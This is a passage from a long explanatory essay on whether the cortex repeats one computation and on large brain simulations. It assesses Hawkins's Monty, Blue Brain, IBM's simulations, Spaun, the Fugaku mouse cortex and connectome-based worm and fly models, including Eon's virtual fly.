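Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta to study the cortex, has the most developed current proposal for a single computation. In his theory, each cortical column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where it senses it. As a fingertip moves over a cup, the column for that fingertip tracks its position relative to the cup and stores the feature it finds at each position. Hawkins thinks columns track position with cells like the grid cells that help animals track their own location.

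The columns then vote on what the object is. Suppose three fingers touch an unseen object. One feels a curved side, which fits a cup, a bowl or a can. Another feels a rim, which fits a cup or a bowl, and the third feels a handle, which fits a cup or a jug. Only a cup fits all three, so the columns can agree at once, whereas a single finger would have to move around the object. The theory gets its name from the idea that each column has its own model of the object.

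*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) cites one anatomical finding to support applying the theory to the whole cortex: columns throughout the cortex send signals to motor regions, including those in areas that anatomists usually call sensory. This fits the idea that every column learns through movement, but it doesn't show that every column builds models of objects.

*The Cortical Column*, a Numenta forum discussion of Horton and Adams's paper, gives the company's answer to the claim that columns have no function, which is that the theory rests on minicolumns and larger columns emerge from them. Minicolumns have similar problems, which weakens this reply. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* concludes that recent research has supported neither a standard minicolumn nor a uniform cortical sheet.

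*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, a software implementation of the theory that repeats a "learning module" based on the cortical column. The modules can take input from any sense, store models of objects and exchange results in a common format. Monty's developers wrote explicit procedures for what they believe a column does, rather than simulating neurons, and they call the result a simple, first-generation implementation.

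The 2025 work reports the first quantitative tests of Monty, which had to recognise household objects and work out which way they were facing by moving a sensor over them. Its models were robust to changed conditions, and voting between modules made recognition faster. This is useful evidence that a repeated module of this design can perceive objects. Planning a holiday or following an argument would be a better test of whether the same module could account for the rest of the cortex, and Monty has not been tested on anything comparable.

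Kurzweil and Hawkins agree that one computation runs throughout the cortex but disagree about what it is. Kurzweil's module recognises a single pattern, which may be only part of a letter. In his 2021 book, Hawkins counts about 150,000 columns, roughly one for every 2,000 of Kurzweil's modules, and says each can recognise many complete objects. The layers and cell types shared across the cortex fit both designs and others, so an engineer who wanted to repeat the module in software could not choose a design from them alone.

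## What large simulations of the cortex have shown

Since 2005, several teams have built cortical circuits in software and then enlarged them. By 2012, one model had more neurons than a human brain. In Kurzweil's plan, the engineer then trains the enlarged circuit, but most of these teams never attempted that step. They measured how fast their models ran and whether their simulated activity resembled recordings from animals.

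### Blue Brain's rat cortex

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, became known for experiments on how the timing of spikes changes synapses. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project with IBM, which wanted to show off its Blue Gene supercomputer. The first target was one column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and the team had a working version by the end of 2006. Fitzgerald (2006) described the eventual goal in *Mind over matter* as a biologically accurate software replica of the human brain, which Markram conceded was more than a few years away. In July 2009 he told a TED conference that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Peace FM Online reported.

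Markram and colleagues described a fuller column in 2015, in *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry*. The model represents 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's touch cortex, with about 31,000 multi-compartment neurons and 37 million synapses. Sorting the neurons by layer and shape gave 55 types, and adding electrical behaviour gave 207. Nobody had traced the wiring of such a block, so a program generated it by placing the cells in the volume, finding where their branches overlapped, and limiting the synapses to match measurements of how densely they occur along axons and how many join a connected pair. The simulations reproduced the results of a range of experiments on tissue slices and living animals, and the team said they did so without any parameter tuning.

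The team also built a larger model by joining columns together, much as the modular-redundancy argument suggests. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* describes a "mosaic" of seven columns arranged in a hexagonal pattern.

Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, criticised Blue Brain before the 2015 results appeared. Seung objected that without a connectome Markram had to assume that axons and dendrites connect at random where they touch, although researchers had already found exceptions. He also saw no clear criterion for success, and argued that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

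Later work partly addresses both points. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, made the model about 140 times larger, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses in eight neighbouring parts of the rat's touch cortex. After fitting a parameter to data on single cells or synapses, they did not readjust it to improve the behaviour of the whole network. That left ten free parameters, all describing input from brain regions outside the model. With these fixed, the model reproduced five published experiments on the sensory cortex of rodents. The team had used two of them for calibration, so the other three are the better test.

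Isbister and colleagues also built a version of the model with different wiring, based on which cells inhibitory neurons tend to target in the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. Inhibitory neurons in the new version received more inhibition and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. Responses to a stimulus grew in the upper layers and shrank in the lower ones. The wiring rules therefore affect activity, but the model performs no task, so it can't show whether they affect anything the cortex does for the animal.

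This work is weak evidence for a uniform cortex, because Isbister and colleagues assumed much of the disputed uniformity when they built the model. They had no data on how the mix of cell types differs between the eight regions, and they applied data from two parts of the touch cortex, one of them outside the model, to all eight. They also filled gaps with measurements from mice and adult rats.

The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically, and explains that the models represent average tissue rather than any specific brain. Markram told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that the Swiss government had given him 330 million Swiss francs. He said his team had built parts of the mouse and rat brains and small pieces of the human brain, so by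 his own account the 2009 forecast failed.

In the same interview he said that researchers probably need to map only 1% of a brain, because it is so well organised that they can predict the rest. This is close to Kurzweil's view that a few rules specify the whole. But the rewired version of Blue Brain's model shows the risk of predicting connections from rules, since the original rules had missed that inhibitory neurons connect preferentially to certain targets.

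### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project, which Markram coordinated, for a grant of about €1 billion over ten years. *Henry Markram*, published by the World Economic Forum, describes the project's aim as a computer simulation of the human brain.

Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists from its core plan, more than 150 researchers threatened to boycott the project in an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more added their names. They objected to the narrow focus on building a brain up from its cells, and to the way Markram and two colleagues ran the project. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015, and the project dissolved its three-man executive committee.

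From then on the project concentrated on shared tools and data. According to Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*, it ended in 2023 with over 3,000 publications, more than 160 digital tools and a research platform called EBRAINS. It did not produce a simulated human brain, but this doesn't prove that building one from cells upward is impossible, because the project changed course before it had seriously tried.

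### IBM's cat-scale simulation

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM chose size over detail. In 2006 it simulated 8 million point neurons, about 40% of the number it attributed to a mouse's cortex. By November 2009 it had reached 1.62 billion, more than a cat's cortex has. The larger model had 8.61 trillion synapses that could change with activity, and its wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of cat cortex (Modha 2009, *Archives for 2009*). Modha says it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and in one place says 83 times slower.

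Memory set the limit on size. The computer had 144 terabytes, which is about 17 bytes for each synapse:

144 trillion bytes ÷ 8.61 trillion synapses ≈ 17 bytes

The model was 4.5% the size of a human cortex, so a full-sized model would have needed about 3.2 petabytes of memory (144 terabytes ÷ 0.045). Modha estimated four petabytes, and predicted that a human-sized simulation might run at close to real time in 2019.

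The researchers stimulated the model and watched activity spread from one population of neurons to another, in a pattern they considered remarkably similar to what experiments on real brains had found. The model also alternated between active and quiet periods, as the cortex does in sleep. In one demonstration they used the IBM logo as the stimulus, and Modha warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo.

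In an angry letter to IBM that he copied to reporters, Markram called the announcement a hoax. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his complaint that point neurons have no branches or detailed ion channels and leave out "99.999% of the brain". Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical” Hoax* (2009) reports that he also said anyone with a cluster of parallel computers could do the same.

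Modha insisted that his simulation was "cat-scale" and kept correcting journalists who thought he had built a cat's brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards advances in high-performance computing, not biological accuracy. IEEE Spectrum also quotes a researcher who doubted that other neural simulators could use so many processors.

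Markram was right that the model could not do what a cat does, but his own model could not do that either. The first model's lack of detail would explain its failure only if the missing details were essential to behaviour, which he had not shown. Seung thought the letter cast doubt on the whole enterprise, because Markram had no better proof that his own model worked like a brain.

### More neurons than a human brain

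In October 2012, IBM ran a much larger simulation on a supercomputer with 1.5 million processor cores. Modha (2012), in *1014*, reports that it had 530 billion neurons, six times the number in a human brain, and 137 trillion synapses, and that it ran 1,542 times slower than real time.

The model consisted of 2.084 billion copies of a "neurosynaptic core", the repeating unit of a chip that IBM was designing. Dividing the totals by the number of copies gives the contents of one core:

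530 billion neurons ÷ 2.084 billion cores ≈ 254 neurons

137 trillion synapses ÷ 2.084 billion cores ≈ 65,700 synapses

These numbers are rounded from the chip's design, a grid in which 256 inputs cross 256 neurons, making 65,536 possible synapses. Each neuron had about 260 synapses, compared with more than 5,000 in the cat-scale model. The record number of neurons therefore reflects the chip's layout more than the brain's anatomy.

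IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, more than the human brain contains, by repeating a single module called a core. No other cortical model has come closer to repeating one module on that scale. IBM divided the cores among 77 regions, connected them at random within each region, and based the connections between regions on the long-distance wiring of a macaque brain. The researchers then adjusted the activity to a critical state, on the boundary between dying out and running out of control. Modha states that this was not a realistic simulation of a human brain. Engineers have configured other networks of the same kind of core to recognise characters and guide robots, but nobody configured this simulation to perform a task.

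Researchers at RIKEN in Japan and Jülich in Germany ran a similar test of capacity in 2013 on the K computer, which later ran the simulation of a human-sized cerebellum. They connected 1.73 billion point neurons at random through 10.4 trillion synapses. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. The researchers said they wanted to find the limits of their software and did not expect to learn anything about the brain.

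The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, includes more biological detail. Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues described it in 2024. It has up to 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and runs on 14,012 graphics processors, on the order of 100 times slower than real time. The program uses scans of one person's brain to set the approximate strength of the connections between small blocks of tissue, then fills in the individual synapses at random.

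Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional scans, which track blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The simulated signals closely matched those of a brain at rest. But the team had used data assimilation, a method also used in weather forecasting, to adjust the model's parameters until its output fitted the measurements, so the close match is partly a result of the fitting. Each block in a scan also averages over a very large number of neurons, so many different networks could produce the same signal. The team also gave the model input for a visual task and compared its responses with a person's scans. This is a more demanding test, but it doesn't check the behaviour of individual neurons.

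In January 2026 researchers at Jülich were preparing to simulate about 20 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human cortex, on JUPITER, Europe's first supercomputer capable of a billion billion operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues observe that the simulations approaching human scale have used simplified neurons. They also find that memory and communication between processors now limit large simulations more than processing speed does. Modha's own group reached the size he had forecast within three years, sooner than he expected, but he overestimated how fast the simulations would run.

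### A whole mouse cortex in detail

A simulation presented in November 2025 comes nearest to combining Markram's detail with Modha's size. It ran on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, and covers the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments. GeekWire (2025) reports that the simulation ran at most 32 times slower than real time, while much smaller models with this much detail are often thousands of times slower.

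The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, supplied the biological data. Its database of cell types determined the model's neurons, and its atlas of connections guided the wiring among 86 regions. The atlas shows which regions project to which and how strongly, so the model is again an average brain rather than a copy of any one mouse's. The published demonstration shows the cortex at rest. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side and had earlier worked on the human-sized cerebellum, calls it "only the first step" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

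Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that the model has fixed synapses, lacks neuromodulators and receives sensory input that is not very detailed. Critics of a scaled-up circuit had expected these omissions, among others. Arkhipov added that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

Arkhipov also thinks that a whole macaque brain of 6 billion neurons would fit on Fugaku. That is over 600 times as many neurons as in the mouse cortex simulation, which already used the entire machine. If computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the slowdown factor would rise from 32 to about 20,000, and simulating one second of activity would take nearly six hours. That might be acceptable for studying a seizure, but it would be too slow to simulate a monkey growing up.

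### Spaun

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada started from behaviour. Its 2012 model, Spaun, has only 2.5 million point neurons, but also an eye that takes in digital images and a simulated arm that writes. The neurons form about 20 areas, each with a job and connections based on those of a real brain area. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith contrasts this structure with IBM's largely undifferentiated mass of neurons.

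Spaun performs eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, repeating a list from memory, counting, answering questions about a list and completing a pattern like those in intelligence tests. When shown "A3", for example, it memorises the digits that follow, then writes out the list when a question mark appears. To do this, it combines each digit with its position in the list, a form of the variable binding that Gary Marcus and colleagues thought the cortex must perform. A model of the basal ganglia controls which areas exchange information at each moment.

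The designers gave Spaun these abilities by calculating most of its connections. In their method, a group of neurons represents a quantity x, and neuron i fires at a rate a_i(x). To make the next group represent some function f(x), they look for weights d_i such that

Σ a_i(x) · d_i ≈ f(x)

and use them to set the strengths of the synapses between the two groups. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, that one neuron fires 100x times a second, and that another fires 100(1 − x) times. Weights of 0.01 and 0 then give x itself, and weights of −0.01 and 0.01 give 1 − 2x. The same two neurons can therefore support different computations, depending on the synapses that lead away from them.

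Eliasmith compared Spaun with rats, monkeys and people. In a gambling task, its choices and the changes in firing in part of its basal ganglia resembled those of rats. Its neurons showed the same changes in rhythm as those of monkeys holding something in memory. When it repeated a list, it made the same kinds of errors as people. When it counted silently, it took as long for each count as people do, and its timing varied more as the count got longer. Its parameters stayed the same across all the tasks, apart from changes it made by learning, which makes it less likely that the designers had simply fitted the model to each result.

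At first, simulating one second of Spaun's activity took about two and a half hours of computing. The table compares Spaun with the larger models. A dash means the modellers' summaries give no figure.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron type | Slowdown factor | Source of the wiring | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | multi-compartment | – | rules based on cell shapes | rat tissue and animal recordings |
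| Blue Brain, 2026 | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | multi-compartment | – | rules, plus data on links between regions | five rodent experiments |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | point | 83 to 1,000 | cat cortex statistics | spread and rhythm of activity |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | point | 1,542 | random within regions, macaque between them | overall activity |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | 2,400 | random | computing performance |
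| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | around 100 | human brain scans | blood-flow signals |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | multi-compartment | 32 | mouse connection atlas | resting activity |
| Spaun, 2012 | 2.5 million | – | point | about 9,000 | calculated for each function | eight tasks, rat, monkey and human data |

### Size and organisation

IBM's 2012 model had 212,000 times as many neurons as Spaun but performed no task, so having many neurons is not enough to perform tasks. Eliasmith attributes the difference to organisation. In his view, the larger models did not relate their neurons to behaviour, which made them hard to judge by what a brain is for.

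Comparing Spaun with the other models can't show how much of its success comes from its brain-like areas, because Spaun also had an eye, an arm and connections that its designers had calculated for the tasks. The other models lacked all of these, and nobody had tested them on recognising digits, so they hadn't failed at it. A fairer experiment would give two models of equal size the same senses and training, but arrange only one into brain-like areas.

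Spaun also does not show that a machine needs the brain's layout to do such things. Artificial networks without any recognisable brain areas read handwritten digits very well, and language models built from nearly identical layers do far more than Spaun's eight tasks. A supporter of Kurzweil could even cite Spaun as evidence, since all its areas use similar simple neurons and were built with a single design method, and they differ mainly in their connections. But people supplied most of those connections, whereas Kurzweil expects them to come from training. Spaun can learn which actions bring rewards, but only in a limited way. Adding neurons would make its calculations more precise but would not enable it to do new tasks.

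A smaller experiment comes closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. In 2022 Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass took a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, which the Allen Institute built from anatomical and electrical data, and trained about 52,000 of its point neurons. The network learned several visual tasks, including classifying handwritten digits and detecting changes in images, and performed well despite noise. A circuit with realistic cell types and wiring statistics can therefore acquire useful abilities through training. But the researchers used a standard method from artificial intelligence that sends precise corrections backwards through the network, and few neuroscientists think the brain does exactly this. Because the tasks were all visual, the result also doesn't show that the same circuit could plan or talk.

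### How much detail a neuron needs

Modellers with a fixed amount of computing have to choose between more neurons and more detailed ones. Most of the work in a simulation goes into updating voltages and delivering spikes. For one second of brain activity, roughly,

updates = neurons × compartments × time steps

deliveries = neurons × spikes per neuron × synapses per neuron

A point neuron that fires 8 times a second through 5,000 synapses, simulated at 10,000 time steps a second, needs 10,000 updates and 40,000 spike deliveries for each simulated second. Dividing it into 300 compartments raises the updates to 3 million, but the number of deliveries stays the same. If the Fugaku model has about 300 compartments per neuron, it tracks about 2.7 billion voltages, more than the 1.62 billion in IBM's cat-scale model, although IBM's had 180 times as many neurons.

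David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure what the extra detail adds. In 2021 they took a multi-compartment model of one large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, fed it random patterns of input spikes, and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. This took a deep network of five to eight layers, whereas a very simple network could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, synaptic channels that pass more current when the voltage of the surrounding branch has already risen, so neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

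This lends some support to Markram's complaint about point neurons. If real cells compute as much as the model cell did, a network of 16 billion point neurons falls well short of a human cortex, even with the right number of neurons. However, the researchers imitated a model rather than a living cell, and random input tested what the cell could do, whether or not a working brain uses it. The number of layers needed also depended on the kind of network they chose. In 2023 Aaron Spieler, Anna Levina and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with slowly fading memories that matched the same model cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the earlier networks had needed millions.

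Complicated neurons increase the computing power a simulation needs, but they are a smaller problem for the modular-redundancy argument. If all cells of one type share the same internal rules, an engineer can describe those rules once and reuse them for every cell. The engineer still has to know which rules matter, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a central unresolved question. They add that recordings of a brain's natural activity often cannot determine a model's parameters. Researchers may have to disturb the tissue and compare its response with the model's.

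### Simulations as instruments

Modellers often reply that critics expect the wrong thing from them. Modha (2007) called cortical simulators "the linear accelerators of neuroscience", and in 2009 he joked that his rat-scale simulation did not sniff cheese and his cat-scale one did not chase the rat. Markram compares a digital brain to the Hubble telescope because researchers can observe every neuron and synapse in it at once. The Allen Institute hopes to use the simulated mouse cortex to study how seizures spread and how the damage in Alzheimer's disease begins.

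Some simulations of the cortex are already useful as research tools. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* used about 210,000 neurons from the Blue Brain model to investigate how cortical cells produce the signals that electrodes pick up. The model neurons' firing after a simulated touch closely matched recordings from animals. Nobody can record from all of those cells in a living rat. A model can serve this purpose without being intelligent, provided that researchers check it against measurements it was not fitted to. The large simulations of point neurons are less clearly useful as tools for neuroscience, though they did test computers. Berkeley Lab notes that the cat-scale simulation helped to find faults in a new machine by using all of its processors and memory.

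Anyone who accepts this defence can no longer cite the same simulations as progress towards intelligent machines, and the modellers have not been consistent on this point. In his 2009 announcement, Modha also said that his field "seeks to engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain". That year Markram told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a conscious machine that would talk back to him. He has since co-founded INAIT, a company that he says has worked out how the brain learns cause and effect and will sell forecasting software and robot controllers based on digital brains. The interview in which he made these claims includes no test results.

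## Copying a particular brain instead of repeating a standard circuit

The large models of the cortex got their wiring from rules, statistics or coarse maps, so they represent typical tissue more than any individual's. Supporters of whole brain emulation want instead to preserve one actual brain, scan it finely enough to see every synapse, and reproduce in software what the scan shows. If two patches of cortex differ, the copy will include the difference, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether it comes from evolution, learning or chance. The plan therefore avoids most of the objections to repeated modules. It also avoids the long training that Kurzweil's machine would need, because a good copy of an adult brain would start with an adult's memories and skills.

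### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the best-known version of this plan after a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what a copy would require. They liked the project partly because it has a clear goal that existing technology might reach if extended far enough. They thought artificial intelligence offered no comparable way to tell how far off success was.

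Under the plan, technicians would fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections and image them, destroying the brain in the process. Software would then trace each neuron through the images, find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate their parameters. This would produce a database in which every object in the scan has a counterpart in the model. A computer would run the model, which would be connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

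Most people at the workshop expected a working copy to need a level of detail between 4 and 6 on the roadmap's eleven-level scale. The 2008 estimates of the computing needed for a human brain rise steeply over that range.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | the firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| 5, electrophysiology | also the voltages, currents and ion channels in each piece of a neuron | 10²² |
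| 6, metabolome | also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |

Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first copies might need features from levels 8 and 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes.

Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that performing the brain's functions would take 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundredth of the level 4 figure. His estimate is lower because he wants to replace neurons with the algorithms they carry out, which requires understanding a region first. Sandberg and Bostrom, by contrast, observe that the physics of small parts is better understood than the purpose of large ones, so a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for can model it at a more detailed level, using more data and computing.

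The workshop settled on an imaging resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. A human brain contains roughly 10²¹ blocks of that size, so the images would fill a billion terabytes at one byte per block. The traced neurons would take up far less space.

Copying a particular brain also relies on assumptions, which Sandberg and Bostrom list so that experiments can test them. One is that researchers can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate each of them accurately. Another is that a copy needs only the brain and some parts of the body. A third is that the scan will reveal enough about each component, or allow modellers to infer it. Researchers have already tested this last assumption on two small animals.

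### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to copy, because it has only 302 neurons and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues count ten complete connectomes since then, covering both sexes and five stages of development. Simulated worms can now reproduce some basic behaviour in a virtual environment, but nobody has shown that any of them matches a living worm's neural activity closely enough to count as a validated emulation.

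A wiring diagram often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on when light hits them and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched for responses in the others. Their pooled results from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably affected the other.

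The team then simulated the same stimulations in a model based on the connectome. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger real ones, but the overall match was poor. The model's R², a measure on which a perfect prediction scores 1, was below 0, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of each known connection to get the best fit, the match improved but was still poor.

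Worm neurons also communicate outside their synapses, which helps explain the mismatch. They release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that drift to other cells with suitable receptors. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it excited three types of neuron that the model predicted it would not affect. These responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, about as quickly as other pairs do.

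The experiment had limits. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, and the model relied on standard assumptions about how fast neurons respond. Drifting chemicals may matter less in a larger brain, and a richer scan could also record which peptides and receptors each neuron has. Still, the worm results show that a modeller can't run a connectome as it stands. Modellers have started to compare their results with the measured atlas, as *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does for a core set of neurons. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, another recent simulation, still leaves out signalling outside synapses.

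### A working model from a fly's wiring

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of one adult fly's brain into a model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation, so the neurons differ only in how they connect. When a neuron spikes, its input to each target is

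input = ± number of synapses × 0.275 mV

The sign is positive if the neuron's predicted neurotransmitter is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The 0.275 mV was the only free parameter, and the researchers did not train the model on any task. The input fades over about 5 ms, and the threshold is 7 mV above rest. With these settings, a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

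The team tested the model on feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. The model's response therefore depends on which connections are strong. The team didn't train the shuffled networks, so the result can't show whether training would have restored the response.

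Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct. Most of these predictions came from a single screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of them did lift the proboscis in living flies. It predicted no effect for the other 95 types, but four of those lifted it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, the accuracy Human Progress quotes for it. But because only 14 types had any effect, predicting no effect for every type would have been 87% accurate. Outside the screen, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

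In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding, but not when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both effects. The prediction was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt.

The model made wrong predictions about some inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until something activates them, so there is no background activity for inhibition to reduce. It also made wrong predictions about a neuron called Usnea, which probably signals with neuropeptides.

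The fly model may look better than the worm model partly because it was tested on easier questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron takes part in a short, well-studied reflex, while Randi and colleagues wanted the size of the response across most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The fly model also falls well short of an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest standard for a working copy requires a substantial range of a brain's ordinary activity, such as the patterns of sleep or waking, and the fly model produces no activity without input. The researchers also tested predictions from one fly's wiring on other flies, so they confirmed features that flies share, not anything peculiar to the mapped fly.

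### An "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company claimed a complete emulation of a fly's brain was controlling the body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain.

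Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a more modest case. The team combined existing parts, mainly the brain model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Every 15 ms the program passes signals from the simulated senses to the brain model, and passes a few of the brain model's outputs to the body. Some outputs steer, one sets the walking speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon uses only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each affects the simulated body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. A model of the fly's visual system also feeds into the brain model but hardly affects what the simulated fly does. Eon says the work doesn't prove that structure alone can account for a fly's full range of behaviour.

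Scientists objected that the video couldn't show how much of the behaviour came from the brain model. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model that can already walk will turn even noisy signals into steps. The foundation itself promotes brain emulation. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

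Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same criticism by building a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* connects the worm's wiring to a fly's body through artificial networks, which the group trained until the body walked. Worms have no legs, so the realistic walking doesn't show that the brain is realistic. Reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the evidence. The group had not tried random wiring in place of the worm's, a test that would have shown whether the worm's circuits contributed anything. One reviewer pointed out that those circuits produce rhythms when a worm crawls, which the trained networks might have used.

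The sphinx is only an indirect test of Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it set the links by hand and trained the controllers by imitation. A direct test would shuffle only the wiring in Eon's brain model. Feeding would probably stop, since shuffling broke the path from sugar to MN9 in the 2024 experiments. Walking might well continue, because the controllers produce the steps.

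Researchers could also look for evidence inside the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for the "bump", a patch of activity in a ring of neurons that tracks the direction a fly is facing. The model also lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes the first dense map to join an adult fly's brain and cord. In that map, motor neurons get most of their sensory influence from the same part of the body, through local loops, and long-range circuits link the loops. Eon's controllers stand in for these circuits, so adding the cord would let the fly's own wiring produce more of the movement.

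### Data as the bottleneck

Eon's team could run a whole fly brain without exceptional computers, but it lacked knowledge of how the parts of a fly behave. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, similarly concludes that the whole field's main need is more and better experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Computing is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One advanced graphics processor can calculate that fast, and four to seven of them, with 288 gigabytes each, would have enough memory. In practice, communication between processors slows such simulations down. Computing could also become the main obstacle again if a copy needs more detail, since the roadmap's level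 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4. But researchers can't find out which level they need without better data.

Modellers need recordings of live brain activity to set the parameters that a scan doesn't reveal, and they must hold back other recordings to check the finished model. No one has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. They use calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow and usually measures them 1 to 30 times a second, too slowly to pick out individual spikes in many neurons. Electrodes can detect every spike, but only from a few thousand neurons at a time. Most recordings last minutes or hours, and the animal usually has to keep its head still.

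Chemical data are even sparser. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of molecules that modulate neurons. Electron microscopy, which has produced nearly all the detailed connectomes, reveals little about a cell's receptors and ion channels. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope and lets researchers label chosen proteins at the same time. Researchers have used it to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex and, separately, to image whole mouse brains quickly at lower resolution. They have not yet combined that speed with that detail.

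Data sets that combine wiring and neural activity from the same individual are rarer still. MICrONS has both for a cubic millimetre of one mouse's cortex, but the fly's wiring came from one animal and most knowledge of how its neurons behave came from others. That is good enough for modelling a typical fly, but copying an individual requires recording its neural activity before the scan, which destroys the brain.

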